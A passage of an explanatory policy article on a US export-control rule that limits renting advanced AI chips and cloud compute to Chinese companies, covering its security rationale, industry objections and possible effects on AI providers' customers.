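The rule hurts Chinese laboratories more because Beijing limits imports of H200s. Washington had cleared some Chinese companies to buy about 100 times as many H200s as a data centre can now rent to Chinese companies without a licence, but laboratories that can't bring American chips into China depend more on renting them abroad.

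The rule should slow the training of large models more than the use of finished ones. Training needs thousands of chips working closely together, and the limit on linked data centres restricts this. A laboratory could run a finished model for customers from several unconnected sites, each below the limit, if it found enough operators willing to take the risk.

Chinese companies may respond by using more Chinese chips. BIS anticipated part of this response, and the November rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have advanced chips made in foreign factories. This restriction also burdens some designers outside China. Holland & Knight notes that designers in Israel can't qualify for the easier treatment that BIS gives to companies in closer partner countries.

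### The security case and the objections

BIS argues that rented computing power can help a foreign military as much as chips it owns, and names weapons development, cyber-espionage, disinformation and the theft of algorithms as possible uses. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, said that China had exploited such loopholes "for years".

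A strong argument for the rule is that the old arrangement made little sense. If a chip was too dangerous to sell to a Chinese laboratory in Shanghai, putting it in Johor and selling the laboratory all of its computing power was hardly safer. A counterargument is that a data centre operator can cut off a tenant, but nobody can recall a chip from Shanghai. That advantage depends on operators monitoring their tenants, and before November few rules gave them a reason to do so.

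Pressure for tighter controls was also growing in Congress. In late October The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, was a Chinese intelligence asset with close ties to Nvidia's chief executive. Megaspeed already faced allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Members of both parties then called for stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill.

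Lawyers for the industry mostly object to how the rule works. The limit is low for a modern data centre, and sellers must rely on what foreign operators tell them about customers they have never met. Confidentiality agreements or local privacy law may prevent an operator from sharing its customers' ownership records, and BIS would treat the failure to share them as a sign of guilt. Companies can send BIS comments until 19 January 2027, but the rule already applies, and the deadline for existing services falls only four weeks after comments close.

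### What providers might now refuse

The rule can't be the reason for OpenAI's block on China or Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned companies, because both are more than a year older. It could require new refusals, however. If Microsoft applied to keep serving ByteDance from Singapore and BIS turned it down, the law would forbid that service, at least on the broad reading of "providing" a model. Microsoft could still offer ByteDance the same models from the United States, so the rule alone would not explain a decision to drop ByteDance altogether.

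Smaller customers are more likely to lose access because a provider is being cautious. Checking who owns thousands of companies in Southeast Asia costs money, and a provider that fears liability under a rule whose meaning is unsettled may find it cheaper to turn away any customer with a Chinese shareholder. A software company in Singapore with a parent in Hangzhou could lose its API access this way even if it uses less computing power than a single H100 supplies.
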